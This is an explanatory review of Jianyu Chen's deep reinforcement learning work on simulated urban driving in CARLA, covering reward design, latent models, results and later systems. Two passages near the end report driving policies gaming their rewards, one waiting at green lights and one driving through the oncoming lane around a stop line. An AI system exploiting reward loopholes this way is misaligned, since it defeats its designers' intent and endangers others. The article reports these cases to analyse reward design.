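# Jianyu Chen's deep reinforcement learning for urban driving and the interpretability of the learned policy

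## Learned driving and Jianyu Chen's first work, up to early 2019

In deep reinforcement learning for driving, a neural network learns by trial and error how to steer and accelerate a car. Jianyu Chen worked on it between 2018 and 2020 as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and trained his networks in simulated city traffic. In 2019 he and two colleagues taught a network to cross a busy roundabout using a simplified overhead picture. Their successor system of 2020 used camera and lidar (laser ranging) data instead, and drew an overhead picture of its surroundings while driving. Chen and his co-authors offered that picture as a remedy for the long-standing complaint that nobody can tell why neural networks drive as they do.

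### Modular and end-to-end driving

Most self-driving cars of the period used a modular system, a chain of separate parts. Perception finds the lanes and other vehicles, prediction estimates where those vehicles will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020) argues that hand-written rules of thumb make such cars overcautious and that engineers have to redo the rules for each new kind of scene. The parts also depend on one another so closely that the system becomes expensive to maintain.

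End-to-end driving replaces the chain of separate modules with one learned system that turns sensor data into control commands. This avoids designing each module by hand, but it leaves engineers without intermediate results, such as a list of detected vehicles, to check when the car hits something. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and add that end-to-end systems had mostly been limited to simple tasks such as lane keeping.

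Such a system can learn in two ways. In imitation learning, the network learns from recordings of an expert's driving to do what the expert did in each situation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network drives, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score higher, without using any recordings.

In the roundabout paper, *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) argue for RL largely by listing the limits of imitation. Expert driving is slow and costly to record. Experts seldom drive into danger, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. And a network that copies people cannot end up driving better than they do. The point about danger is a good argument for RL if the network trains in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, though what it learns there is only as good as the simulated traffic. In 2019,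 the number of attempts RL needs was still keeping it out of city driving.

### How reinforcement learning works

The policy is the function that chooses the car's steering and acceleration from its input. In Chen's work it is a neural network. After each short time step, the environment sends back a number called the reward, which might be positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision. The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less and the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The goal of RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

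Suppose a car is at the entrance to a roundabout with a tight gap in front of it. If it goes now, it has a 90% chance of getting through and earning 10 points, and a 10% chance of crashing and losing 50. Going is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. If it waits one step, it earns nothing in that step but is then certain to earn the 10 points, because a wide gap follows. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9 points, so it is the better choice. These values are called Q-values, and each is the expected return from taking an action in a given situation and following the policy from then on. With γ = 0.3, waiting would be worth only 3 points, so the car would take the tight gap. How cautious the car becomes therefore depends on the γ and the rewards that the researchers choose.

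In practice, the odds are unknown, so the learner has to estimate Q-values from experience. It uses the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action now should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what the policy does next. Training adjusts the network's estimates to bring them closer to satisfying this equation, one recorded step at a time. Methods that do this without learning to predict the environment are called model-free. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) notes that model-free RL can in theory learn any task, but that methods with a model tend to need less data.

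Several model-free algorithms recur in Chen's papers. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every action on a short fixed list and chooses the action with the highest value, so it can steer only in coarse steps. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found substantial overestimation in some Atari games. In their double DQN (DDQN), one network selects the next action and an older copy of that network evaluates it. This removes only part of the bias, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

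*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can produce smooth steering and acceleration. It trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values, and another, the actor, to output the action with the highest estimate. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that overestimation persists in actor-critic methods and that double DQN's remedy does not work for them. The paper's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics, uses the lower of their two estimates, and makes some of the updates less often. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives while it learns. Chen and colleagues present SAC as a way to address the other methods' need for large amounts of data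 and their sensitivity to settings.

All of these methods learn faster from a small input than from a large one, and a camera image is thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to driving. A network can compress its observations into a short list of numbers called a latent state. One way to do this is with a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses the image into the latent state and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training needs no labels. It brings the rebuilt image closer to the original and keeps the latent numbers close to a standard bell-curve distribution. But because a VAE learns to rebuild the whole image, it can lose details that matter for driving but take up little of the image, such as a pedestrian far ahead. Kendall and colleagues thought, for a similar reason, that compression alone would probably not be enough and that the reward should help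 determine which details are kept.

### CARLA, and the state of the field in 2018

Chen ran his 2019 and 2020 driving experiments in CARLA, an open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built on a commercial game engine (*CARLA*, 2017). It has towns with traffic and pedestrians, adjustable weather, and simulated cameras. It also provides the exact position of every vehicle, so Chen could draw overhead pictures of the traffic without first detecting the cars.

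The same 2017 paper compared three drivers. The modular one used a network to label the pixels of the camera image, a rule-based planner, and a conventional controller. The imitation learner trained on about 14 hours of human driving. It used the method from *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017), which also gives the network commands such as "turn left at the next intersection". The RL driver used the A3C algorithm, which collects experience from several copies of the simulation at once. Its reward rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collisions and with straying onto the sidewalk or the opposite lane. It trained for 10 million steps, equivalent to about 12 days of non-stop driving. The table gives the percentage of test drives that reached their destination in time, in the training town and in a new one, both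 in the training weather.

| Task | Modular, training town | Imitation, training town | RL, training town | Modular, new town | Imitation, new town | RL, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 98 | 95 | 89 | 92 | 97 | 74 |
| One turn | 82 | 89 | 34 | 61 | 59 | 12 |
| Full route, empty streets | 80 | 86 | 14 | 24 | 40 | 3 |
| Full route, with traffic | 77 | 83 | 7 | 24 | 38 | 2 |

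These percentages overstate how well all three drove, because a collision did not end a test drive. RL did far worse than imitation, even though it trained on about twenty times as much driving. In traffic in the training town, it strayed into the opposite lane about once every 180 metres.

These results are probably weak evidence about RL in general. The table covers one early algorithm, trained directly from images for relatively few steps, while other RL work commonly used hundreds of millions. The RL driver also lacked the data augmentation (artificially varied training images) that helped the imitation learner. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that RL is sensitive to its settings and that a realistic simulator is too slow for the usual long search for good ones. They checked that their A3C learned a maze task well within 10 million steps, so a simple programming error looks unlikely.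 *CIRL* (2018) soon returned to the same driving tasks with a network that learns first by imitation and then by RL.

The state of the art in deep reinforcement learning on real roads in 2018 was the work of Kendall and colleagues, who drove a two-seater Renault Twizy on a 250-metre stretch of private road. They fitted the car with a single forward-facing camera and trained a DDPG policy on board. The reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so the policy scored best by going as far as possible without help. Learning from raw pixels took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and the safety driver still had to step in once on the test run. When a VAE encoded the images first, 11 attempts and 15 minutes were enough for a run without any intervention. The task was not trivial, since a car that held the wheel straight needed an intervention about every 23 metres.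 The VAE had made little difference in their simulator, but it helped on the real road, where images are messier. The car kept to low speeds and met no traffic. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team abandoned the attempt and removed it from the training data.

### Chen's route into the subject

Chen came to learned driving from control engineering. He finished a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and moved to Berkeley the same year. His supervisor there was Masayoshi Tomizuka, a control specialist who had been on the faculty since 1974. The earliest papers in Chen's CV are about planning a car's motion by mathematical optimisation, and none of their titles mentions learning. He spent part of the summer of 2017 at Denso International America, a branch of the Japanese car-parts maker, and later summers at the self-driving companies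 nuTonomy and Waymo. Denso also funded both of his 2019 papers on learned driving and the 2020 paper. He finished his doctorate in 2020 and became an assistant professor at Tsinghua that November.

*Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Distinct Behaviors* (2018), by Chen, Wang and Tomizuka, was his first RL paper on driving and concerns a single decision. A simulated car is approaching a crosswalk when the light turns yellow, with three seconds left until red. The car can brake or hurry through, and anything in between is bad. Chen, Wang and Tomizuka argue that this is hard for an ordinary network to learn because it tends to compute smooth functions, so it will blend two behaviours that should stay separate. Learning is harder still because the reward comes only at the end.

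They split the policy. One small network learned to stop, another learned to pass, and a third, above them, learned which to use. For comparison, they also trained a single "flat" network that mapped the situation straight to an acceleration. After 5,000 rounds of training, it still collected a clearly lower return than the split policy, whose upper network needed only 150 rounds on top of the 2,000 used to train a lower one. The flat network had learned to try to pass every time, so it ran far over the stop line when the light turned red early.

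The comparison was uneven because Chen and his colleagues knew in advance that the problem had two solutions and designed a separate reward for each lower network, whereas the flat network had to learn the division from the overall reward alone. The scene also contained no other vehicles. The paper already mentions interpretation as a benefit of splitting the network, and the design does provide it. One can read whether the upper network selected stopping or passing, and the car's acceleration depends on that selection.

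City traffic first appears in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, March 2019), which uses imitation instead of RL. The input is an overhead picture of an area 40 metres on a side. It shows the lane markings, the planned route as a thick blue line, and the recent positions of the car and its neighbours as fading boxes. The route turns purple when the traffic light is red. A network uses this picture to predict the path the expert would take over the next moments, and a conventional controller follows that path. The expert was the same scripted controller that drove the other simulated cars, so 100,000 training frames were easy to collect, but the network learned to copy a program rather than a human driver.

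A well-known problem with imitation is that a small error takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the network has no example to follow, and the errors grow. Chen and colleagues therefore disturbed the expert's driving for one second in every eight and recorded how the expert recovered. On recorded data from the training town, the network trained without these recoveries predicted the expert's path slightly better than the one trained with them, with an average error of 0.16 metres against 0.18. Yet it got through an intersection in only 16% of trials, compared with 96% for the network trained with recoveries.

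The system also has a safety controller that can override the network. For each nearby vehicle it computes an index, φ = D − d² − α·ḋ, where d is a distance whose contours are ellipses around the other vehicle, ḋ is its rate of change, and D and α are constants. The index is higher when the other vehicle is closer or approaching faster. Once the index reaches zero, the controller allows only commands that lower it, and uses the one nearest to the network's original command. With this controller, the success rate rose from 96% to 100% at the intersection and from 84% to 96% at a roundabout, over 50 trials each.

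The proof that the layer keeps the car safe assumes that the car starts from a safe state and stays within the permitted commands, which the controller computes from simplified equations of motion. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it a guarantee of safety, and in the training town the full system still had a collision about every 8.9 kilometres. In a new town the car drove 11.7 kilometres between collisions, against 0.44 for CARLA's earlier modular driver, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Chen's car received exact positions from the simulator, while the modular driver had to find the road and the traffic in camera images. The tests also used different new towns, and Chen's had no pedestrians.

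In one of the failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the car hit a fence at a small roundabout. They attributed this to the method, which trains the network only to copy paths and so gives it no concept of a collision. They proposed adding RL, with a penalty for hitting obstacles.

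## Learning to cross a roundabout from an overhead picture, 2019

Later in 2019, Chen turned to RL to train a driving policy for a busy roundabout. He and Bodi Yuan were joint first authors of the paper, written with Tomizuka and published at the IEEE Intelligent Transportation Systems Conference. They trained the new policy from reward alone instead of adding RL to their imitation learner as they had proposed earlier that year.

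### From traffic to 64 numbers

Chen and colleagues kept the overhead picture from their imitation work. A camera image changes with the weather, the light and the texture of the road, and a network needs examples of all of these before it can ignore them. A list of detected vehicles avoids that problem, but its length changes with the traffic. An ordinary network needs an input of fixed size, which the overhead picture provides however many cars it shows.

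The bird's-eye image still covers a 40-metre square, with 32 metres ahead of the car and 8 behind. It still shows the route and the fading boxes, green for other vehicles and red for the car itself. The program draws it at 256 by 256 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64, so each pixel covers about 0.6 metres.

A VAE then compresses the image. To train it, Chen and his co-authors saved 50,000 images while a simple controller drove around the roundabout. The controller did not have to drive well, because the VAE learns only what such images look like. The VAE's encoder reduces each image's 12,288 colour values to a latent state of 64 numbers. The researchers copied the encoder into the RL networks and froze it, so RL could change how the policy used the 64 numbers but not what information they carried.

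The paper contains a slip at this point. It gives the VAE's objective as

D_KL(q(s|o) ‖ p(s)) − E[log p(o|s)]

and says that training maximises it. Here o is the image, s the latent state, q the encoder and p(o|s) the decoder's probability for the original image. The first term measures how far the latent numbers stray from a standard bell curve, and the second is the error in the rebuilt image. Both should be small, so this is a loss to minimise. Maximising it would train the network to rebuild images as badly as possible. The rebuilt images in the paper look much like the originals, so the error is almost certainly in the text and not in the code.

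### Reward and exploration

The three RL algorithms, DDQN, TD3 and SAC, all used this encoder and the same reward, which is the sum of five terms:

- the car's speed v, or 10 − v once v exceeds 5, so that speeding pays less;
- −0.5α², where α is the steering angle, for smoothness (the paper calls this a penalty but prints it without the minus sign);
- −10 for a collision with another vehicle;
- −1 when the car is more than 2 metres from its route;
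- −0.1 at every step, to discourage standing still.

The last term can do little to discourage standing still, since it applies to a moving car too. A stationary car is worse off mainly because it earns no speed reward. The collision penalty is also modest, equal to the reward for two steps at the best speed, so the deterrent must come largely from the future reward a car loses by crashing. The penalty for leaving the route is even smaller. A car travelling at 5 off its route still earns about 3.9 per step, unless the drive ends there. Chen and colleagues tried penalties that grew with the distance from the route, but the fixed one worked better.

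The car held each action for four frames, which cut the number of decisions in a drive to a quarter. With ten frames, it had difficulty making turns because it could not correct its steering often enough.

The three algorithms explored differently. DDQN sometimes took random actions, as is usual, but chose those with higher estimated Q-values more often. For TD3, the researchers added random noise to the steering and acceleration. The noise shrank during training, while also rising and falling periodically. Later in training, it also increased as each drive progressed, so the car could drive fairly steadily through the part it had already learned and experiment beyond it. SAC needed no added randomness because its policy is random by design.

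### Results

The task was to enter the central roundabout of a CARLA town, pass two exits, leave by the third and reach a goal point beyond it. Training and testing used the same roundabout. On empty roads, SAC reached the goal most of the time after 100 training epochs. DDQN and TD3 drove well as far as the second exit and then made slow progress.

The researchers then put 100 vehicles in the town, nearly half of them around the roundabout, and trained again. SAC began to reach the goal frequently after about 200 epochs. They tested each trained policy 50 times. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached each checkpoint.

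| Algorithm | Entrance | First exit | Second exit | Third exit (the one to take) | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 86 | 80 | 74 | 64 | 58 |
| DDQN | 80 | 52 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| TD3 | 88 | 74 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

SAC failed on 7 of its 50 drives before the first checkpoint, then on 3, 3, 5 and 3 over the stretches that followed. Its failures were spread along the route, with between 7% and 14% of the remaining drives failing on each stretch after the entrance. By contrast, 37 of TD3's drives reached the first exit, but only one reached the second.

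With 50 trials, a success rate of 58% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 71%, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Chance variation in the test drives therefore does not explain SAC's lead in reaching the goal. These intervals do not account for variation between training runs, however, and another run of the same algorithm could have produced a better or worse driver.

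Chen and colleagues attribute SAC's lead to its exploration. This is plausible, since the other two algorithms had also slowed down after the second exit on empty roads, where traffic could not be the cause. But they did not test this explanation separately, and the algorithms also differed in network layers and learning rates. DDQN also had to choose from a fixed list of actions.

Their other comparison is much weaker. As a baseline, they trained DDPG directly on front-camera images, using the settings from its original paper. On empty roads the car kept turning right until it left the lane, and they did not test it in traffic. They conclude that the new method is significantly better than the baseline, which is true of the two complete systems. But the baseline used a different input, algorithm and exploration method, and had no pretrained encoder, so the comparison cannot show how much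 the overhead picture helped. Running SAC on camera images, or DDPG on the overhead picture, would have separated the effect of the input from that of the algorithm. Kendall's team had already taught DDPG to follow a real road from a front camera, so the camera input alone does not explain why the car only turned right.

### Why the car hit the vehicle in front

Almost all the failures were rear-end collisions. To keep a safe distance, a driver needs to know how fast the car in front is moving, and the policy could get this only from the fading boxes. Its own car's speed was also shown only by fading red boxes. A VAE tends to lose small details like this fading, which has almost disappeared in some of the paper's rebuilt images. Because the encoder was frozen, it could not learn from collisions to keep the fading.

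Chen and colleagues' explanation is convincing but untested. They could easily have checked it by adding the speeds to the 64 numbers.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) provide some indirect evidence in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*. They also froze a pretrained encoder before RL, but their input was a single front camera. They argued that an autoencoder would lose the traffic lights, which cover only a few pixels, so they trained their encoder on labelled images to recognise the state of the lights and the type of object at each pixel. When they left the state of the lights out of this training, the share of lights that the car passed legally fell from 97.6% to 80%. So a detail that the encoder isn't trained to keep can be missing when the policy needs it.

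The same paper suggests a second possible cause. Its reward normally sets a desired speed that drops behind an obstacle or at a red light. When Toromanoff and colleagues kept the desired speed constant, so that the car had to learn to brake only from failed drives, it passed just 42% of pedestrians without hitting them, compared with more than 80% under the normal reward. Chen's reward also favoured one speed whatever was ahead, so although it penalised collisions separately, better information about speed might not have been enough to stop the rear-end collisions.

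### Later reinforcement learning in CARLA

OpenDILab, which develops open-source RL software, rebuilt the method in its driving platform DI-drive. *Latent Reinforcement Learning* describes this larger version, which uses seven-channel images of 192 by 192 pixels and 128 latent numbers. It includes DDQN and TD3 but not SAC, the only algorithm that reached the goal in Chen's tests with traffic. With DDQN the car turned smoothly, despite having only ten steering positions. With TD3 the steering jumped between −1 and 0.8, nearly its full range, while the throttle stayed at 0.9. The developers say the car still drives well, but list the steering as something to improve. They give no success rates, so the rebuild is evidence that others could run the method, but it is unclear whether they matched Chen's results.

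Toromanoff and colleagues won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA Challenge. They also tested their driver on the original CARLA task of full routes with traffic, rebuilt for a newer version of the simulator. It completed every route in the training town in training weather, compared with 7% for the RL driver of 2017.

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) also uses an overhead picture and cites Chen's as a similar input. Its driver, Roach, receives the car's own speed as a number, and past positions of other vehicles as separate image layers instead of faded colours. Roach has no VAE, so the reward also trains the encoder. An extra penalty on large steering changes prevents the car from weaving. Roach learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that did better than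 expected and limits the size of each adjustment. In busy traffic, it hit another vehicle about once every 25 kilometres. Zhang and colleagues fixed the weakness Chen had identified, but they changed too much at once for this result to confirm his explanation of the rear-end collisions.

Roach was built mainly to train a second network, which learned from camera images to imitate Roach's driving. Roach itself drove with exact positions from the simulator. PPO, which Chen had not included in his comparison, has since become a common choice for RL in CARLA, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

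Roach had a driving score of 85 on 76 standard CARLA routes. This score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a factor for each infraction. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, kept Roach's design but had the policy choose an acceleration and a sideways offset, from which a conventional planner computes a path. They report a score of 80 for their system and 75 for Roach when they reran it. The ten-point gap between Roach's original score and its rerun score is twice the improvement they report.

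More generally, summed rewards like Chen's can let a car accumulate reward by waiting. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that a car trained with Roach's reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Standing at a red light earned the full speed reward at every step, and green phases were short, so the car scored well by waiting for the next red. Their replacement rewards only progress along the route. Minor infractions such as speeding multiply that reward by a factor below one, and a collision ends the drive. The maximum total reward is therefore fixed, so waiting cannot increase it.

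The simpler reward gives the learner less guidance, and at first it did worse, scoring 21 against 34 for Roach's reward with 256 samples in each training batch. With 1,024 samples per batch, it scored 38, while the score with Roach's reward fell to 2. Larger batches make it practical to run many simulators in parallel, and Jaeger and colleagues went on to train with 300 million samples, 30 times as many as Roach had used. They did not try SAC, and suspect that their reward would be harder to learn from with algorithms based on Q-values.

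The table gives driving scores on Longest6 v2, a harder CARLA test with routes of one to two kilometres and traffic at up to 80 km/h.

| System | Input | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | exact positions | imitation | 74.7 |
| PDM-Lite | exact positions | hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | overhead picture | RL | 64 |
| CLEAR | front camera | imitation, then RL | 39.9 |
| Roach | overhead picture | RL | 22 |

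RL does not lead this table. PDM-Lite receives the type of each incident in advance and has special rules for it. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a network to imitate PDM-Lite, but it also made mistakes. It swerved for roadworks that the researchers had moved out of its lane, and ignored a warning sign once they removed the cones behind it. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started from a camera-based network that had learned by imitation and scored 18.4. They then used RL (PPO) to train it to correct its planned path. This more than doubled the score, though the result is still far below what CaRL achieves with perfect knowledge of the traffic.

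The highest scores for RL come from self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn from each other. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion kilometres in the Gigaflow simulator. The policy scored between 92 and 99 on three older CARLA benchmarks. It receives lists of vehicles and lanes instead of a picture. Its network handles lists of any length by keeping only the largest value of each feature, so one of Chen's reasons for drawing the traffic no longer applies.

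Other groups may find this hard to repeat. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a similar method with networks a tenth of the size and a map of Tartu, and scored between 17 and 30 on the same benchmarks. Most of the red-light violations they examined came from a difference between their rule and CARLA's. In about 16% of them, however, the car exploited a loophole in the reward. It was penalized only for crossing the stop line, so it drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

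Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, have since trained a self-play policy that sees the road from the driver's viewpoint, in simple drawings with vehicles as coloured boxes. It drives nearly as well as a version that receives exact positions. Chen's overhead picture had both removed the visual clutter and changed the viewpoint. The *Pictura* result suggests that removing the clutter mattered more, at least when training covers some 35 million kilometres. Yin and colleagues have not yet adapted the policy to real camera images.

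## Learning from camera and lidar through a latent state, 2020

In January 2020, Chen released a preprint with Tomizuka and Shengbo Eben Li, who works on intelligent vehicles at Tsinghua University. The paper describes a system that drives from camera and lidar data instead of the bird's-eye image, and produces an image of that kind as one of its outputs. *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* accepted the paper that December and printed it in June 2022.

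### Inputs and outputs

The camera supplies a forward view of 64 by 64 pixels. The program turns the lidar data into an overhead image of the same size. It projects the laser points onto the ground plane and colours each cell red or green, depending on whether the cell contains points at ground level or above. It also draws the planned route on this image in blue.

The system still receives part of the old overhead picture, because a route planner supplies the route and the lidar image is already an overhead view. The network has to infer where the lanes and road edges are and which laser points belong to vehicles. Chen and colleagues use both sensors because lidar measures positions accurately on all sides, while the camera better shows the condition of the road ahead.

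The system draws an overhead picture, called the semantic mask, which shows the road, the route and the traffic much as the 2019 bird's-eye image did. During training, the simulator supplies the correct mask for every moment, and the network learns to reproduce it. After training, the system draws the mask from sensor data alone. For a real car, human annotators or an existing perception system would have to supply the correct masks for training.

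### The latent state and the networks around it

The method uses five variables at each time step. The observation x is the pair of sensor images, a is the action, z is the latent state and m is the mask. The fifth, O, marks whether an action is optimal and appears only in the derivation of the training method. With a prime for the next time step, the learned parts are:

- the filter, q(z′ | z, a, x′), which updates the latent state from the last action and the new sensor images;
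- the dynamics, p(z′ | z, a), which predict the next latent state before the new images arrive;
- the decoders, p(x | z) and p(m | z), which rebuild the sensor images and draw the mask;
- the policy, π(a | z), which chooses the action.

Each is a neural network that gives a probability distribution for the variable before the bar, based on those after it.

The VAE of 2019 compressed each picture separately, while the filter combines each new observation with the previous latent state. It can therefore estimate how fast a car is moving and keep track of a car after a truck has blocked it from view.

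The dynamics can also run without further sensor data. In an example on their project page, Chen and colleagues gave the system three steps of camera and lidar images and then let the dynamics predict the rest. The masks decoded from these predictions followed the surrounding vehicles accurately. When driving, the policy chooses each action from the current latent state without using such predictions, so the RL is still model-free.

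Most of this design comes from *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (2019), in which Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues used images to train simulated bodies to run, walk and catch a ball. Their latent state has two layers, of 32 and 256 numbers. The filter first computes the new 32 from the new image, the last action and the previous 256. It then computes the new 256 from the new 32, the same action and the previous 256. Chen and colleagues used the same structure and sizes. Their two sensor images contain 2 × 64 × 64 × 3 = 24,576 colour values, so the latent state of 288 numbers is about 85 times smaller.

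Lee and colleagues also compared features of the latent model and found that links across time improved learning the most. Versions with these links learned better than ordinary VAEs, which treated each image separately. This supports Chen's move away from the single-image VAE, although none of the tests involved traffic.

Chen and colleagues added the mask and a second sensor. They also gave the policy the latent state, which only the critic uses in Lee's method. Lee's policy works from the history of images and actions instead, because the filter gives a range of possible situations and training draws one sample from it. If the sensors leave it unclear whether a car is behind a truck, one sample may contain the car and the next may not, so a policy that receives the sample can act as if one possibility were certain.

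Lee and colleagues found that the choice of input for the policy made little difference in their tests, but they warned that a policy based on the latent state could become overconfident in uncertain environments. City traffic is uncertain, but Chen and colleagues did not try the alternative input.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Chen and colleagues derive the training of all these networks from one quantity, which is a probability. It covers the recorded sensor images, the recorded masks, and the event that every action from now on is optimal. To bring rewards into it, they define the probability that an action is optimal as

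p(O = 1 | z, a) = exp(r(z, a)),

where r is the reward. The definition is a mathematical device that turns the search for high rewards into a search for probable events. Strictly, exp(r) is a probability only if r is zero or negative, and a moving car mostly earns positive rewards. Subtracting a large constant from every reward would repair this, and it would not change which policy is best as long as all drives have the same length.

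Calculating the probability exactly would mean adding up every possible sequence of latent states and future actions, which is infeasible. The usual solution is to choose a distribution q over these sequences and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This gives a lower bound:

log p(x, m, O | a) ≥ E_q[log p(x, m, O, z, a⁺ | a) − log q(z, a⁺ | x, a)]

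Here x, m and a are the recorded sequences, a⁺ stands for the future actions, z covers both past and future, and E_q is the average over sequences drawn from q. Training raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the left-hand side.

For the recorded steps, q uses the filter. There are no sensor images of the future, so for later steps q uses the dynamics and the policy. The model p uses the same dynamics for those steps, so the dynamics terms cancel. The bound then splits into two sums, apart from a constant.

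Recorded steps: E_q Σ [log p(x | z) + log p(m | z) − D_KL(filter ‖ dynamics)]

Future steps: E_q Σ [r(z, a) − log π(a | z)]

The first sum trains the environment model. Its first two terms are high when the decoders rebuild the sensor images and the mask well. The third, D_KL, is a penalty that measures how far the filter's estimate, made with the new images, is from the dynamics' prediction, made without them. If a car ahead keeps moving as predicted, the new images change the estimate little and the penalty is small. The penalty trains the dynamics to predict better and discourages the filter from storing unpredictable details.

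The second sum trains the policy. The term −log π is large when the chosen action is unlikely, and its average, the entropy, is highest when the policy spreads its choices widely. Maximising reward and entropy together is called maximum-entropy RL, the problem SAC solves. Here the bonus for randomness follows from the choice of exp(r) and the bound, so it is not an arbitrary addition to SAC.

Lee and colleagues point out that using the model's dynamics for the future steps also prevents the policy from learning overly optimistic actions. If q were not fixed to the dynamics at those steps, optimizing it could raise the bound by favoring futures in which other drivers always brake in time.

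SAC then works with the latent state in place of the real situation. The critic moves its estimate Q(z, a) towards

r + γ[Q̄(z′, a′) − log π(a′ | z′)],

where a′ is the policy's next action and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. This is the Bellman equation with the randomness bonus added. The policy, in turn, moves towards choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q).

In the earlier roundabout example, waiting was worth 9 points and going was worth 4, so the policy would wait with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁴), or 99.3%. If every reward were ten times smaller, the probability would be only 62%. The scale of the reward affects how randomly the car drives because the bonus has a fixed weight of one in Chen's equations. Lee and colleagues adjust this weight automatically during training.

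### Which errors train the encoder

The researchers froze the encoder in 2019, but in 2020 it is part of the filter and keeps learning from the policy's drives. Its training data therefore cover the situations the policy gets into, including those before a crash.

It is less clear whether the encoder also learns from the reward. Chen and colleagues describe the learning as joint, but they give separate losses for the latent model and for RL, with different batch sizes and learning rates. They do not state whether the errors of the critic and the policy also adjust the encoder. In Lee's method, those errors do not adjust it; the images train the latent model, and RL uses it unchanged.

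If Chen and colleagues also followed Lee in this, the encoder would keep only details that help rebuild the sensor images or the mask. The mask would then be useful for training as well as explanation. It shows roads, routes and vehicles but leaves out buildings and sky, so learning to draw it should push the encoder to keep what a driver needs. Toromanoff's team had used labelled images for this purpose a few months earlier.

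If the second sum of the bound were used to adjust the filter, the filter could learn to estimate that the road is clearer than it is, because the sum is higher when the expected reward from the latent state is higher.

### Reward and training

The reward at each step is

r = v − 200c − 10f − o − 5α² − 0.2|α|v² − 0.1,

where v is the car's forward speed in metres per second and α is the steering angle in radians. The other three variables are normally 0. After a collision c becomes 1, above 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) f does, and outside the lane o does. The term with |α|v² penalises sideways acceleration, so the car should slow down in bends.

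At 7 m/s with 0.05 radians of steering, the car receives a reward of 7 − 0.0125 − 0.49 − 0.1, or about 6.4, per step. A collision subtracts 200, which cancels about 31 such steps, whereas in 2019 it cancelled two steps at the best speed. If the crash also ends the drive, the car loses its later rewards, which at a steady 6.4 per step total up to 640 with the discount factor of 0.99 that Chen and colleagues used.

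The penalty for leaving the lane is still small, with the same car earning 5.4 per step outside its lane instead of 6.4. The reward has no term for red lights, and the description of the mask does not include them, although the overhead picture in Chen's imitation paper showed them. The other cars in the simulation stopped at red lights, but for the trained car, stopping at one increases the expected reward only if driving on is likely to cause a crash.

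Training took place in a CARLA town 400 metres square, with intersections, roundabouts, about 6 kilometres of road and 100 other vehicles. The task was therefore broader than the 2019 one, which used a single roundabout. Each drive began at a random place, with the traffic rearranged, and lasted at most 500 steps of 0.1 seconds, enough to cover about 400 metres at the desired speed.

As in 2019, the car held each action for four frames during training, but in the tests it chose a new action at every frame. This allows finer steering but could also make the latent model's predictions less accurate, a risk that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. If the latent dynamics had learned how far traffic moves in 0.4 seconds, they would predict too much movement for a step of 0.1 seconds, and the filter would have to correct the error.

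### Driving results

Chen and colleagues trained three variants of their method. The full version receives the sensor images and generates the mask. The second reconstructs only the sensor images and uses no mask labels. The third receives the correct mask as its input, as if a perfect perception system had already found the road and the traffic.

The baselines were DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave them the same encoder layers as their own system, followed by a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that carries information from one step to the next. The baselines had no decoders, so they had to learn what to keep from the images using the reward alone.

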